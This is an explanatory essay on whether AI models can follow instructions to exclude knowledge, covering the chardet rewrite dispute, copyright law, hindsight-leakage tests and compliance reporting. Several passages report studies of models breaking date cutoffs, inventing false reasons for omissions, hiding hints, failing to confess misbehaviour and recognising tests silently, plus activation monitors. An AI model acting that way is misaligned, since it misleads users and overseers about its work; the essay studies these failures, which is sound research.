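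Some of the difference came from Blanchard. His requirements ruled out the large tables that made the old library slow to load, so the old code's faults influenced the new design. A clean room allows this, because the person who writes the specification is supposed to know the original.

Blanchard looked at three other encoding detectors, from Firefox, Google and IBM, to judge what Claude would have written without chardet. All three first check for a marker at the start of the text that identifies the encoding, then rule out encodings in which the bytes would be invalid, and use statistics to choose among the rest. The new chardet does this too, so the model could have learned its general plan, like the year of the survey voyage, from many other documents. The comparison is imperfect because IBM's detector draws on the same Mozilla research as chardet, and the author of the Firefox detector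 worked at Mozilla, although he reused no code from Mozilla's old detector.

### Pilgrim's objection and the replies

Pilgrim objected to how the new version was made, so the similarity scores don't address his objection. He wrote that it made no difference whether the new version was a complete rewrite, because those responsible had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". He added that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

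Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a way to ensure that the new program does not derive from the old one. He admitted that the two roles had not been separated as usual, but argued that he could show the same result by measuring the code.

Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current version of the LGPL, wrote in a comment that Willison quotes that he saw no basis for concluding that 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected expression from earlier versions in the new code or put forward another workable theory of how it broke the licence. He added that he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself. Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright and calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious efforts of its kind.

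Bruce Perens, a veteran advocate of open-source software, came to a similar conclusion. According to Blanchard, Perens advised against rejecting an AI-assisted program over legal risk if tests had shown that it had little similarity to other works. Perens compared AI to a blender whose output is "unrecognizable as derived from any one source". That is too strong as a general description, given the Harry Potter result. His advice is safer because it depends on testing each program. He was much more worried about the consequences for programmers, and *AI can rewrite open source code* (2026) quotes him as saying that the entire economics of software development are "dead, gone, over, kaput!"

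Pilgrim and his critics were partly answering different questions. Pilgrim was right that exposure makes it impossible to rule out influence. Fontana asked whether the new program contains anything the old licence still covers, which a person can investigate by comparing the two programs.

Blanchard later switched to an even more permissive licence, partly to avoid the question of whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-written code. Chardet's release notes now credit changes to "Dan Blanchard via Claude".

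### Copying without knowing it

Copyright law has long dealt with people who cannot say where an idea came from. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), a federal court in New York considered whether George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" copied "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. The songs used the same two short musical phrases in almost the same pattern. The judge did not believe that Harrison had copied deliberately. He concluded that Harrison had known the earlier song and had subconsciously reused its tune while composing, and he ruled that this was still infringement.

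Someone who claims infringement in the United States has to prove copying, but because there is rarely a witness, courts let them prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to their work and that the two works are similar. A defendant's sincere belief that their own work is original doesn't rule out infringement. The belief may be mistaken, as Harrison's was, and unknowing copying harms the owner of the earlier song about as much as deliberate copying. A defendant who created the work independently has not infringed, however similar the result, and a clean room provides evidence of independent creation by ruling out access.

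By the same reasoning, if Claude had reproduced protected parts of the old code, Blanchard would not be excused merely because he had told Claude not to copy or because Claude said it had complied. Access is easy to show, since Blanchard had maintained the library for years and Claude could describe it from memory. His defence therefore rests on the lack of similarity between the two programs. If they had turned out alike, a clean room would have given him a second defence.

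Programs can be similar in structure as well as in text. Blanchard relies on a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), in which a court breaks the older program down into levels, from its overall structure to its individual lines. The court filters out what copyright does not protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and anything the task dictates, then compares what is left with the new program. Blanchard argues that nothing protected remains after the filtering, because the architecture is new and the small overlaps are facts or common Python code. Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer whom he cites, agrees that architecture matters more than text, and accepts that a genuinely new architecture could make the change of licence legal.

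A program can pass this test even if the old code clearly influenced it. Copyright allows a programmer to learn an idea from a protected work and express it in a new way, but doing so would not fully comply with Blanchard's instruction. A court ruling in his favour would therefore not show that Claude had followed the instruction.

### The Copilot ruling

The clearest recent ruling on AI and open-source code leaves most of these questions open. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a case that programmers had brought against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding tools Copilot and Codex. OpenAI had trained its models on public code from GitHub, and the programmers gave examples in which Copilot had reproduced their code almost word for word without their names, copyright notices or licence terms.

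The programmers based the claim on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering copyright management information. Judge Miller (2026) wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* that they faced enough risk of harm to sue but had not described a violation. By their own account, Copilot created new works that had never contained the information, so it had not removed anything from an existing copy.

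The court did not decide whether training on the programmers' code was lawful or whether the new code infringed copyright. The programmers had never claimed that the new code did, as EFF (2025), a digital rights group, pointed out while the appeal was pending. They also suggested that the companies had removed the information before training, but they raised this too late for the court to consider. Two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal. According to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), the head of the Open Source Initiative stressed that the lower court still has to decide whether the companies honoured the programmers' licences.

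Even under section 1202, the ruling does not protect all AI-generated code. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, an industry association that had supported the companies in court, notes that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed copyright management information from a copy.

Pilgrim instead complained that 7.0.0 is a modified version of his library and must keep its licence. The Ninth Circuit had no reason to consider when an AI rewrite counts as a modified version. A Third Circuit ruling against a defunct legal research company over content from Westlaw, a legal database, does not directly answer that question either. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed it was not deciding a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

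## How can an outsider tell whether barred knowledge was used?

Blanchard had both the old chardet and the new one, so he could compare them. An outsider usually has nothing similar to compare with a forecast or an explanation, since a model can use a fact without repeating any text. Most outsiders also lack the weights and training data that influence functions require. They have only the model's answers and sometimes the probabilities it gave to each possible next word. They can still change the prompt and check whether the answers change in a way that barred knowledge would explain.

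### Forecasts on days the model remembers

A forecast has lookahead bias if it uses information from after the date of the forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* tests for this by checking whether a model predicts share prices better on days it seems to remember. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B two prompts for each company and date. In the first, they asked whether a news headline was good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the second, they gave only the company's name and the next trading day's date, and asked whether the price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown".

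The recall score is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". In July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. With no headline in the prompt, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999 for that day.

The researchers then fitted this equation, with further terms for each company's and each date's average return:

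return = b₁ × forecast + b₂ × recall + b₃ × (forecast × recall) + error

- The return is the percentage change in the share price on the next trading day.
- The forecast is +1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad.
- Recall is the recall score, from 0 to 1.
- b₃ measures how much more closely returns follow the forecast when recall is high.

Suppose every share price moves by 1% a day, up or down. On days the model does not recall, it forecasts the right direction 52 times in 100. An investor who followed its forecasts would gain 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04% a day on average, so b₁ is 0.04. On days it recalls with certainty, it is right 60 times in 100, and the average gain is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20%. This gain equals b₁ + b₃, so b₃ is 0.16. If the headlines are equally informative on both kinds of day, the extra accuracy probably comes from memory.

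However, b₃ can also be positive when memory does not help at all:

| Days | Forecast is right | Size of the daily move | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recalled | 52% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Recalled, and memory helps | 60% | 1% | 0.20% |
| Recalled, but only the moves are larger | 52% | 5% | 0.20% |

The last row describes a realistic worry. Newspapers write more about shares on days when their prices move a lot, as Kodak's did, so a model is more likely to have learned about those days. Adjusting for the average return of each company and date would not remove this problem.

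Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, the average gain rose from 0.14% at zero recall to 0.30% at full recall. A similar test on company spending also gave a positive b₃, but it was barely statistically significant (t = 2.01).

The researchers repeated the test on headlines from 2024, after the model's training cutoff, and b₃ was no longer significant. They treat this as confirming that memory caused the earlier result. But the recall score was below 0.0001 for every day in the new sample, so recall varied too little for the regression to estimate b₃ well. The forecasts alone also predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as in the earlier years, which shows how much two periods can differ for reasons other than memory.

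A high recall score means the model is confident, but it can still be wrong. The direction it recalled did predict returns, but a typical difference in the recalled direction was associated with only 3% of a typical difference in returns, so many of its confident answers must have been wrong.

The researchers say that b₃ can show whether leakage exists but not how large it is. When forecasts are numbers, the test can miss even the most extreme leakage, in which a model repeats the true outcome. Its forecasts and the outcomes then rise and fall one for one, as they do on average for an honest forecaster with no hindsight. The researchers exclude this case by assuming that the relationship never weakens as recall increases. The test also averages over thousands of forecasts, so it cannot identify which ones used memory.

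### The same figures under a false date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) kept the economic figures in the prompt the same and changed the date. In one example, the prompt gives US growth, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and asks for the interest rate a year later. The model is told not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. One version gives the real date of the figures, May 2005, and the other gives a false one, early 2030. A model that obeys has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be about the same.

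They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with a cutoff three years before the real date. For each version they collected 100 forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth from three open models released in 2025: Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They compared the two sets of forecasts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and all three models failed on all three variables.

The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic. The figures for November 2008 showed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. The models usually described the start of a recession when the prompt gave the real date, but when it gave 2030, they treated inflation as the greater risk and forecast higher values. DeepSeek's explanations for the real date often mentioned no barred events and seemed reasonable, so a reader who hadn't seen the 2030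 version would have had little reason to suspect them.

The models could have failed in this way without using the outcome. The cutoff for the November 2008 forecast was November 2005, so a model could fail by using events from 2006 to 2008. Kimi did this openly when it mentioned stress in the financial system. That broke the instruction, but a real forecaster in 2008 would have known about that stress too. A model might also have misread the instruction and taken the stated current date as the cutoff.

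Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran another version with the cutoff set at the date of the forecast. The models failed again, but this result is also ambiguous. A model forecasting as if it were 2008 can legitimately use what it learned about that year in training, which does not help it with a forecast for 2030. This problem, which the researchers call context bias, makes a backtest misleading even without leakage, because a model forecasting the real future will not have learned the same background in training.

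Some answers contained clear hindsight. In a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

The models might also react to the date itself, for example by associating 2030 with different economic conditions. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff near the models' release dates and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The differences were generally much smaller, although some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month. Large differences remained when they compared each real date with the same month in 2030. A simple reaction to the date is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

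A model that passed might still have used barred knowledge. It could recognise the figures as those of November 2008 under either date and give the same informed forecast twice.

### Removing the names

An outsider can also hide any details that the model might link to the outcome. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested this on 2,554 claims that human fact-checkers had judged, many of them about events in 2020. They asked Qwen3-14B whether each claim was true, without giving it evidence. They then replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders and asked again.

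Without the names, the model's overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims it accepted fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy changed little because 68% of the claims were false, and the model rejected more of those too. It was no more accurate without the names than if it had called every claim false.

A claim without names is harder to check, even for someone who has no memory of the outcome. Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, an old OpenAI model, to separate this loss of information from the loss of a memory cue. OpenAI had finished collecting the model's training text by December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims.

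| Model | True claims accepted, with names | True claims accepted, without names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 13% |
| phi-4 | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-2-XL | 39% | 69% |

GPT-2-XL could not have memorized most of the outcomes, and it accepted more of the true claims after the names were removed. Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of the drop in Qwen3 came from losing its memory cues.

This kind of control is a good idea, but GPT-2-XL is too weak to support that conclusion firmly. Even with the names, its results imply that it accepted about 29% of the false claims and 39% of the true ones. It could barely tell them apart, so removing the names could not lower its accuracy much. A capable model with no memory of 2020 might have made good use of the names, for example by applying what it knew about a politician's earlier career. A better control would be a model as capable as Qwen3 but trained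 only on older text.

Lu and Setiawan also checked whether missing names simply made Qwen3 more inclined to answer "false". If so, they argue, its confidence should have fallen equally for true and false claims. The probability it gave to "true" fell by 0.28 on true claims but by only 0.09 on false ones. However, Qwen3 had initially accepted only 15% of the false claims, which left less room for a fall. The number of claims it accepted fell by 69% among the true ones and 59% among the false ones, so a general shift towards "false" could explain much of the change.

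The replacements also changed the meaning of some claims. The software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so a true claim about a Russian vaccine became a claim that some place had developed a vaccine to fight some person. Qwen3 went from complete confidence in the original claim to rejecting the altered one, which was sensible because vaccines aren't made to fight people.

Hindsight can also enter through the context. In a separate test, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3 the evidence that came with each claim, and its accuracy was 84.4%. Accuracy was 78.2% when they removed all evidence they could not date to before the claim, but this left many claims with no evidence. Among claims that still had some, the difference was 3.1 percentage points. An outsider should therefore check the dates of any supplied documents before attributing hindsight to the weights.

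### Was the text in the training data?

Most membership inference methods measure how predictable a text is to the model. One of them, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the least probable fifth of the tokens. A new text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and the hope is that a text from its training data will contain fewer.

Roy and colleagues tried to use such scores to remove remembered outcomes from share-price forecasts. They first reported that this greatly improved returns, but withdrew that result in a second version after peer review led them to find errors. For example, they had subtracted trading costs from the competing strategies but not from their own.

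The revised paper is more useful as a warning about how to test these methods. For each prompt and date, the researchers checked whether membership scores could identify which of seven models had a training cutoff after that date. The raw scores reached an AUC between 0.64 and 0.99, depending on the method, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

For most dates, however, the models that had not seen the date were three versions of GPT-2, and the others were newer models from different families. These models produce scores on different scales regardless of the text. When Roy and colleagues adjusted for each model's usual scores, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, so the raw scores had mostly distinguished GPT-2 from the newer models.

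Part of their original score separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, because they had calculated it from the same cutoff dates they used to define the groups.

These results come from models with at most 7 billion weights. The prompts came from templates, so the models had probably never seen those exact texts, even when they had learned about the share price on that date. But the results fit earlier findings that Roy and colleagues cite. Duan and colleagues found that membership inference on pretraining data was close to guessing. Das and colleagues outperformed the leading methods on nine published test sets without using a language model's scores, because the texts in the training data differed from the others in easily detectable ways, such as their age.

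Membership inference may work better on a large collection than on a single passage, because weak signals from many passages can add up. Even a perfect result would show only that the model trained on the text. The teacher who barred the textbook on seafloor spreading may already assume this, and wants to know whether the book affected the explanation.

### Probes of internal activity

A model can read a fact in its context or recall it from its weights and write the same sentence either way. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference between the two cases in the model's activations. They ran each prompt twice, once with a passage in the context and once without. In selected layers, they measured how far the passage had shifted the activations at the last token along a chosen direction. They trained a simple classifier on these shifts to predict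 whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

Across nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods that used only the probabilities of the passage's words had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.60. This suggests that activations can contain evidence that the text does not reveal.

The comparison has the flaw that Das and colleagues had criticised. The passages labelled as seen were Wikipedia text from before March 2017, and those labelled as unseen were from after February 2018, so the classifier could have learned to recognise older text. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with passages on more similar topics, and the AUC changed by at most 0.06. This does not rule out the problem, because passages on the same topic can still come from different periods.

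The labels may also be wrong. The models came out years after 2018, and their developers could easily have included later Wikipedia articles in the training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels indicate only likely exposure.

On another set of passages, called MIMIR, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55, no better than guessing. On a set of book extracts where the seen and unseen passages came from different sources, the same method reached 0.84 to 0.97. MIMIR takes both groups from the same collection of Wikipedia text, so the simplest explanation is that the classifier relies on differences that MIMIR lacks. The models may also have trained on both groups. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the MIMIR result to a difference in source between the two groups, which is hard to accept because such a difference would normally make them easier to separate.

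Even with perfect labels, the classifier would predict only whether a passage was in the training data. A model trained on that passage can still take its answer from the copy in its context. Yu and colleagues say their method cannot establish which source a single answer came from. They suggest testing it on answers where researchers have forced the model to use either its context or its memory.

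### What a recall question and an exact match can prove

A model may have learned an outcome even if it cannot answer a direct question about it. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, warns that a failed question does not rule this out, because another prompt might bring out the answer. GPT-5, for instance, often picked the right value for economic facts it had said it did not know.

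This also affects the regression on share prices, which assumes that the model remembers nothing about the days it marks "unknown". If forecasts on those days use memory too, the regression compares days with more leakage to days with less, and b₃ understates the leakage.

Xu and colleagues point out that other common safeguards have similar gaps:

- Removing names may leave enough detail to identify the event.
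- A company's stated training cutoff is a claim that nobody outside has checked.
- Forecasts may get worse after the cutoff because markets have changed, which is the difficulty with estimating the gap between simulated and true ignorance from two periods.

The question of whether the model might already have known the outcomes applied to 16 studies. Of these, 11 reported nothing about it, and none documented it fully. Researchers can disagree about the training cutoff even for an old and well-known model. Roy and colleagues give October 2019 for GPT-2, nearly two years after the date Lu and Setiawan give for the end of its training text.

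An exact match does not prove that a text was in the training data. A model is very unlikely to produce 50 words of a news article by chance, but Liu and colleagues got exact matches for passages even from models they had retrained without those passages.

They also produced such matches deliberately. They took short texts that were too recent for the models to have seen, such as part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made 2,000 altered versions of each. In some versions they replaced up to half of the tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly changed the case of letters. After fine-tuning on the altered versions, several small models could complete the originals. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights, trained on versions with half the tokens replaced, reproduced one text exactly, although it had never seen an intact copy.

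An exact match is still useful evidence, because Liu and colleagues found no case where a retrained model completed a deleted passage without help from similar text or an easy pattern. If a model recites a distinctive paragraph from the textbook, it almost certainly learned it from the book or from something that copied the book. The match cannot show which, and a reference model trained without the textbook might recite the paragraph too if its training data included a copy.

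### Reading the activations

Reading a model's written reasoning is likely to become less useful as a check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses less on fully explaining how models work and more on tools that can soon help detect unwanted behaviour from activations.

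*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which translates activations into ordinary language. The researchers train two copies of the model they want to study, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Both copies receive a greater reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions helped to reveal cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

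The training rewards a description when the second copy can rebuild the activation from it, and does not directly reward truth. A description may therefore contain errors, so an investigator would need to confirm it another way.

For a forecast with a prompted cutoff, a description of the model's activations that named the election's winner would be stronger evidence of leakage than a carefully worded explanation from the model. It would not prove leakage, because the model may represent the winner without using that knowledge in its forecast. An investigator could test this by suppressing the part of the activations that represents the winner and checking whether the forecast changed. If it moved from 70% to 55%, and suppressing unrelated concepts had no such effect, the knowledge had probably affected the forecast.

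Neither step would identify the document from which the model learned the result. This matters a great deal for the textbook but little for a cutoff date, which bars every report of the result.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can try this on those models. They would need the company's help to examine the activations of a closed model such as Claude. Anthropic uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

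## What should a model say when it cannot know whether it complied?

Few people who tell a model to leave out some knowledge will run a regression or train a probe to check the result. Most will ask the model whether it complied, or rely on a note that it adds to the answer. Suppose the model gives the teacher an explanation of seafloor spreading and adds, "I did not use the textbook." That statement may be false, or true only by luck, and the teacher cannot tell which by reading it.

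### Lies, honest mistakes and claims without grounds

A liar asserts something they believe to be false in order to mislead. If a model opened a copy of the textbook, still has that step in its context and denies it, the denial is a lie or very close to one. (Philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs, but here it is enough that the model has the information and can report it correctly in other circumstances.)

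An honest mistake is a false claim that the speaker had reasons to believe. For example, a subagent might open the textbook and return a summary that doesn't mention having done so. If the main model then said that nobody had opened the book, it would be wrong but would have decent evidence for its claim.

A claim can also have no grounds, even if it is true. Someone who says that the number of stars in the galaxy is even has about a 50% chance of being right but no evidence for it. A model usually has no grounds for saying "I did not use the textbook" if it means that the book had no influence, because it cannot compare its answer with one from a model that never learned from the book.

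Bayes' rule shows how much such a statement is worth:

odds of compliance after the statement = odds before × P(statement | complied) / P(statement | did not comply)

Suppose the teacher starts out thinking it equally likely that the book did and did not influence the explanation. If the model denies any influence 98% of the time in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the teacher learns nothing from the denial. Now suppose the model says instead that it did not open the book, and the teacher starts out thinking this is as likely to be true as false. Because the model can consult the log, it says this 98% of the time when it is true and 2% of the time when it is false. The odds that it did not open the book rise from 1 to 49, a probability of 98%.

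A model can therefore have good grounds for saying it did not access the material, but it should rely on the log rather than on its impression of the session. According to the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. The log also has to cover any subagents, as the chardet rewrite showed.

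To confirm that it hasn't quoted the textbook, a model has to compare its writing with the textbook's text. Without that text, it can only look for passages it happens to remember. But opening the textbook to check would break the ban on access. A separate program can make the comparison and return only the sentences that need rewriting.

A model often has better grounds for admitting that knowledge it was asked to leave out influenced its answer than for denying it. A model that can name the winner of an election has good evidence that it is not forecasting in ignorance of the result. Failing to name the winner is much weaker evidence of ignorance, because the model may have learned the result anyway.

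### How models explain an omission

Even when a model has the relevant information, it may not report it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each question, there was an item the models almost always included, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's written reasoning, as if the model had written it, saying to leave that item out. The model continued from there and wrote its list.

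The planted reasons for avoiding an item were either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (for example, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name). The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Item still in the list, extreme reason | Item still in the list, plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
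|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, all three models included the item more than 99% of the time, so the planted text caused most of the omissions. When asked about the omissions, the models often made up other explanations, such as wanting to cover a wider range of fields.

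The models can only have concealed the reason if it was still in their context when the researchers asked. It may not have been, because the standard chat formats for these models usually remove earlier reasoning before the next turn. Hao and colleagues do not say directly whether they kept this reasoning for every sample, but they print two full conversations with DeepSeek-R1 that include it. In one, the model refers to the hostile motive in its new reasoning, concludes that it cannot reveal this motive, and plans an explanation based on the dates of Einstein's work.

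The disclosures are also evidence that the models had access to the planted text. A model could hardly guess that it had left out Einstein because it hated humans, yet each model gave the extreme reason in 24% or more of its replies to at least one question. Qwen3-235B also disclosed plausible reasons about four times as often as extreme ones. Lack of access doesn't explain that difference well, unless the researchers handled the two kinds of conversation differently. Concealment therefore better explains at least a good part of the result.

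However, the instructions in the printed conversations may have encouraged concealment, because they told the model that its reasoning was private and that the user could not see it without permission. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with an instruction that the user may ask about anything in the reasoning.

The disclosure rates may also be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the model had left the item out, but in another that they asked it after all 30,000 runs with a planted reason. If they asked it every time, DeepSeek-R1's rates include many runs in which it had no omission to explain. Assuming that all its disclosures came from runs in which it had left the item out, its disclosure rate in those runs would be about 63% for plausible reasons, up from 35.3%, but only about 7% for extreme reasons, up from 5.1%.

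The researchers also found that Qwen3-8B's activations partly matched patterns associated with flattery and dishonesty while it gave its explanations. They examined only explanations that followed a planted reason, so it isn't clear whether these patterns are weaker when the model explains an ordinary omission.

Unlike a planted thought, an exclusion instruction comes from the user. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues put a similar hostile sentence in the user's message, and DeepSeek-R1 said it had left out Abraham Lincoln because the user had told it to. A model is therefore likely to be candid about having received an exclusion instruction, but it is harder to say whether it will be candid about having broken one.

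Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found that models acknowledged the influence of hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a certain answer. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged this between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Using a simpler keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers.

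Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. That may be true, but nobody had asked them about the hints, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question would not normally include an explanation of what influenced it. Models also do not simply hide whatever looks bad. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

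Someone who wants an honest compliance note faces two problems. The model may have a record of opening a barred file and fail to mention it, which better training could correct. But if the textbook influenced the order of topics, the model may have no record of that to disclose.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's rules fit instructions to leave out knowledge quite well. Under them, a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if it cannot proceed. It should not lie or withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. It should also be forthright about its knowledge, confidence and actions, especially where these might surprise a reasonable user.

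One of OpenAI's examples is close to the teacher's request. A user asks for a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables, and the model is very unsure whether it has succeeded. In the approved reply, the model says it tried to meet the requirement but the user may want to double-check. OpenAI counts the same poem without this note as a violation. The teacher cannot check for the textbook's influence the way a user can count syllables, so a note about the textbook has to do more than ask the teacher to check.

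OpenAI allows a model to say untrue things when a reasonable user would not expect the truth, as in counterfactual reasoning. With a prompted cutoff, a user might tell a model to answer as if it were 2018. If the model then writes that nobody has heard of Covid-19, it is playing the part the user asked for. But if the user asks whether its answers drew on later events, the user expects the truth, and the model should stop playing the part and give it.

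The rule against lying has an exception that weakens anything a model reports about its sources. A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model can explicitly instruct the model to hide certain facts. In one example, a company has fine-tuned GPT-4 on its own data and does not want users to know. OpenAI allows the model to reply that it is not sure what it is based on. Someone who asks such a product where its knowledge came from might therefore get an evasive answer that follows the rules.

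These quotations and examples come from the October 2025 edition. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic publishes and uses in training, asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence and reasoning. It says the reasoning before an answer should reflect what actually drives Claude's behaviour. It also describes a good professional as honest about what they did and did not do. The constitution sets these high standards because people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

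A model can follow the rule about reasoning only as far as it has access to what drives its behaviour. Where it lacks that access, calibration matters more, and a calibrated model would not claim to be sure that a book had no influence on it.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so the rules do not guarantee how a model will behave.

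### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has also tried to train models to admit their failures. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 answer a request and then write a separate report on its own compliance. This report, which they call a confession, lists the instructions that applied, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

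Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. How good this is depends on how often it misbehaved. It would have failed to confess 11% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 40% of its responses, but 44% if it misbehaved in only 10%. Training reportedly made confessions only modestly more honest, so the model was already fairly candid when asked in this way.

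Confession training should help with breaches a model can detect, such as opening a forbidden file, copying a passage from its context or ignoring a word limit. It should also help with the problem Hao and colleagues studied, in which a model can identify why it left something out but gives another reason.

Training a model with a judge that grades its confessions cannot do much about influence that neither the model nor the judge can detect. Suppose the textbook affected which example the model chose. The judge sees the instruction, the answer and the confession, but it has no reference model either. Rewarding reports of full compliance teaches the model to deny influence confidently, while rewarding admissions of possible influence teaches it to admit possible influence every time.

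Researchers could supply the missing labels when they can make the comparison themselves. In the secret-word experiments, for example, they could measure how much the word changed the stories and reward the model for estimating that change accurately. A model trained this way might learn to recognise some influence from its context. It is much less clear whether the skill would carry over to knowledge from its training data.

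### Four ways to respond

A model that receives an exclusion instruction could promise to comply, refuse, comply without comment, or comply where it can and state the limit.

A model can keep a promise not to open the old code, but it cannot guarantee that nothing from that code will affect its work, because it cannot find everything it learned from it. A programmer reassured by such a guarantee may skip the similarity tests that could reveal a problem.

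Refusing avoids a false claim but is often unhelpful. The teacher may only want an explanation that doesn't quote the textbook or copy its structure, and a model can do most of that. Refusal makes sense when any influence from the barred knowledge would make the answer worthless, which is nearly the case in a backtest of forecasting skill.

Complying without comment is fine when the user only cares about what appears in the output. Someone who asks for a birthday poem that doesn't mention age doesn't need to be told whether age influenced the poem. But if the user evidently cares about influence, they will probably take silence to mean the model met the whole request. A programmer who plans to change a library's licence would want to know that the model had probably trained on the old version, and leaving this out could be what OpenAI calls a lie of omission.

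The best response is usually to follow the instruction wherever the model or the user can check compliance, make a reasonable effort on the rest, and say which part nobody has checked. This gives the user the work they asked for and the information to decide whether it is good enough. It also matches OpenAI's rule that a model should say explicitly what it cannot fulfil and then follow the rest.

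### Caveats that nobody reads

One objection is that a model would have to add this caveat to almost every answer, because a barred source might have influenced any of them, and people soon stop reading a warning that appears every time. If a model adds "I may have been influenced by this source" to every answer, whether or not it was, the caveat is at least true. But its likelihood ratio is 1, the same as that of the unfounded denial, so it does not help the user tell a contaminated answer from a clean one.

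A user can still learn something about the method from such a caveat. A teacher, for example, may not know that a model told not to use a book still retains what it learned from it. Repeating this warning adds nothing, so the model should give it once and afterwards mention only what is specific to an answer, such as a figure it associates with that book.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when it would, or should, change what the user does. By this standard, a programmer about to publish code under a new licence needs the warning, while a student who wants an explanation in fresh words probably doesn't. An extra sentence may break a program that reads the answer, so a developer who collects 500 forecasts should get the warning before the run or in a separate field.

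### When "I cannot know" is too modest

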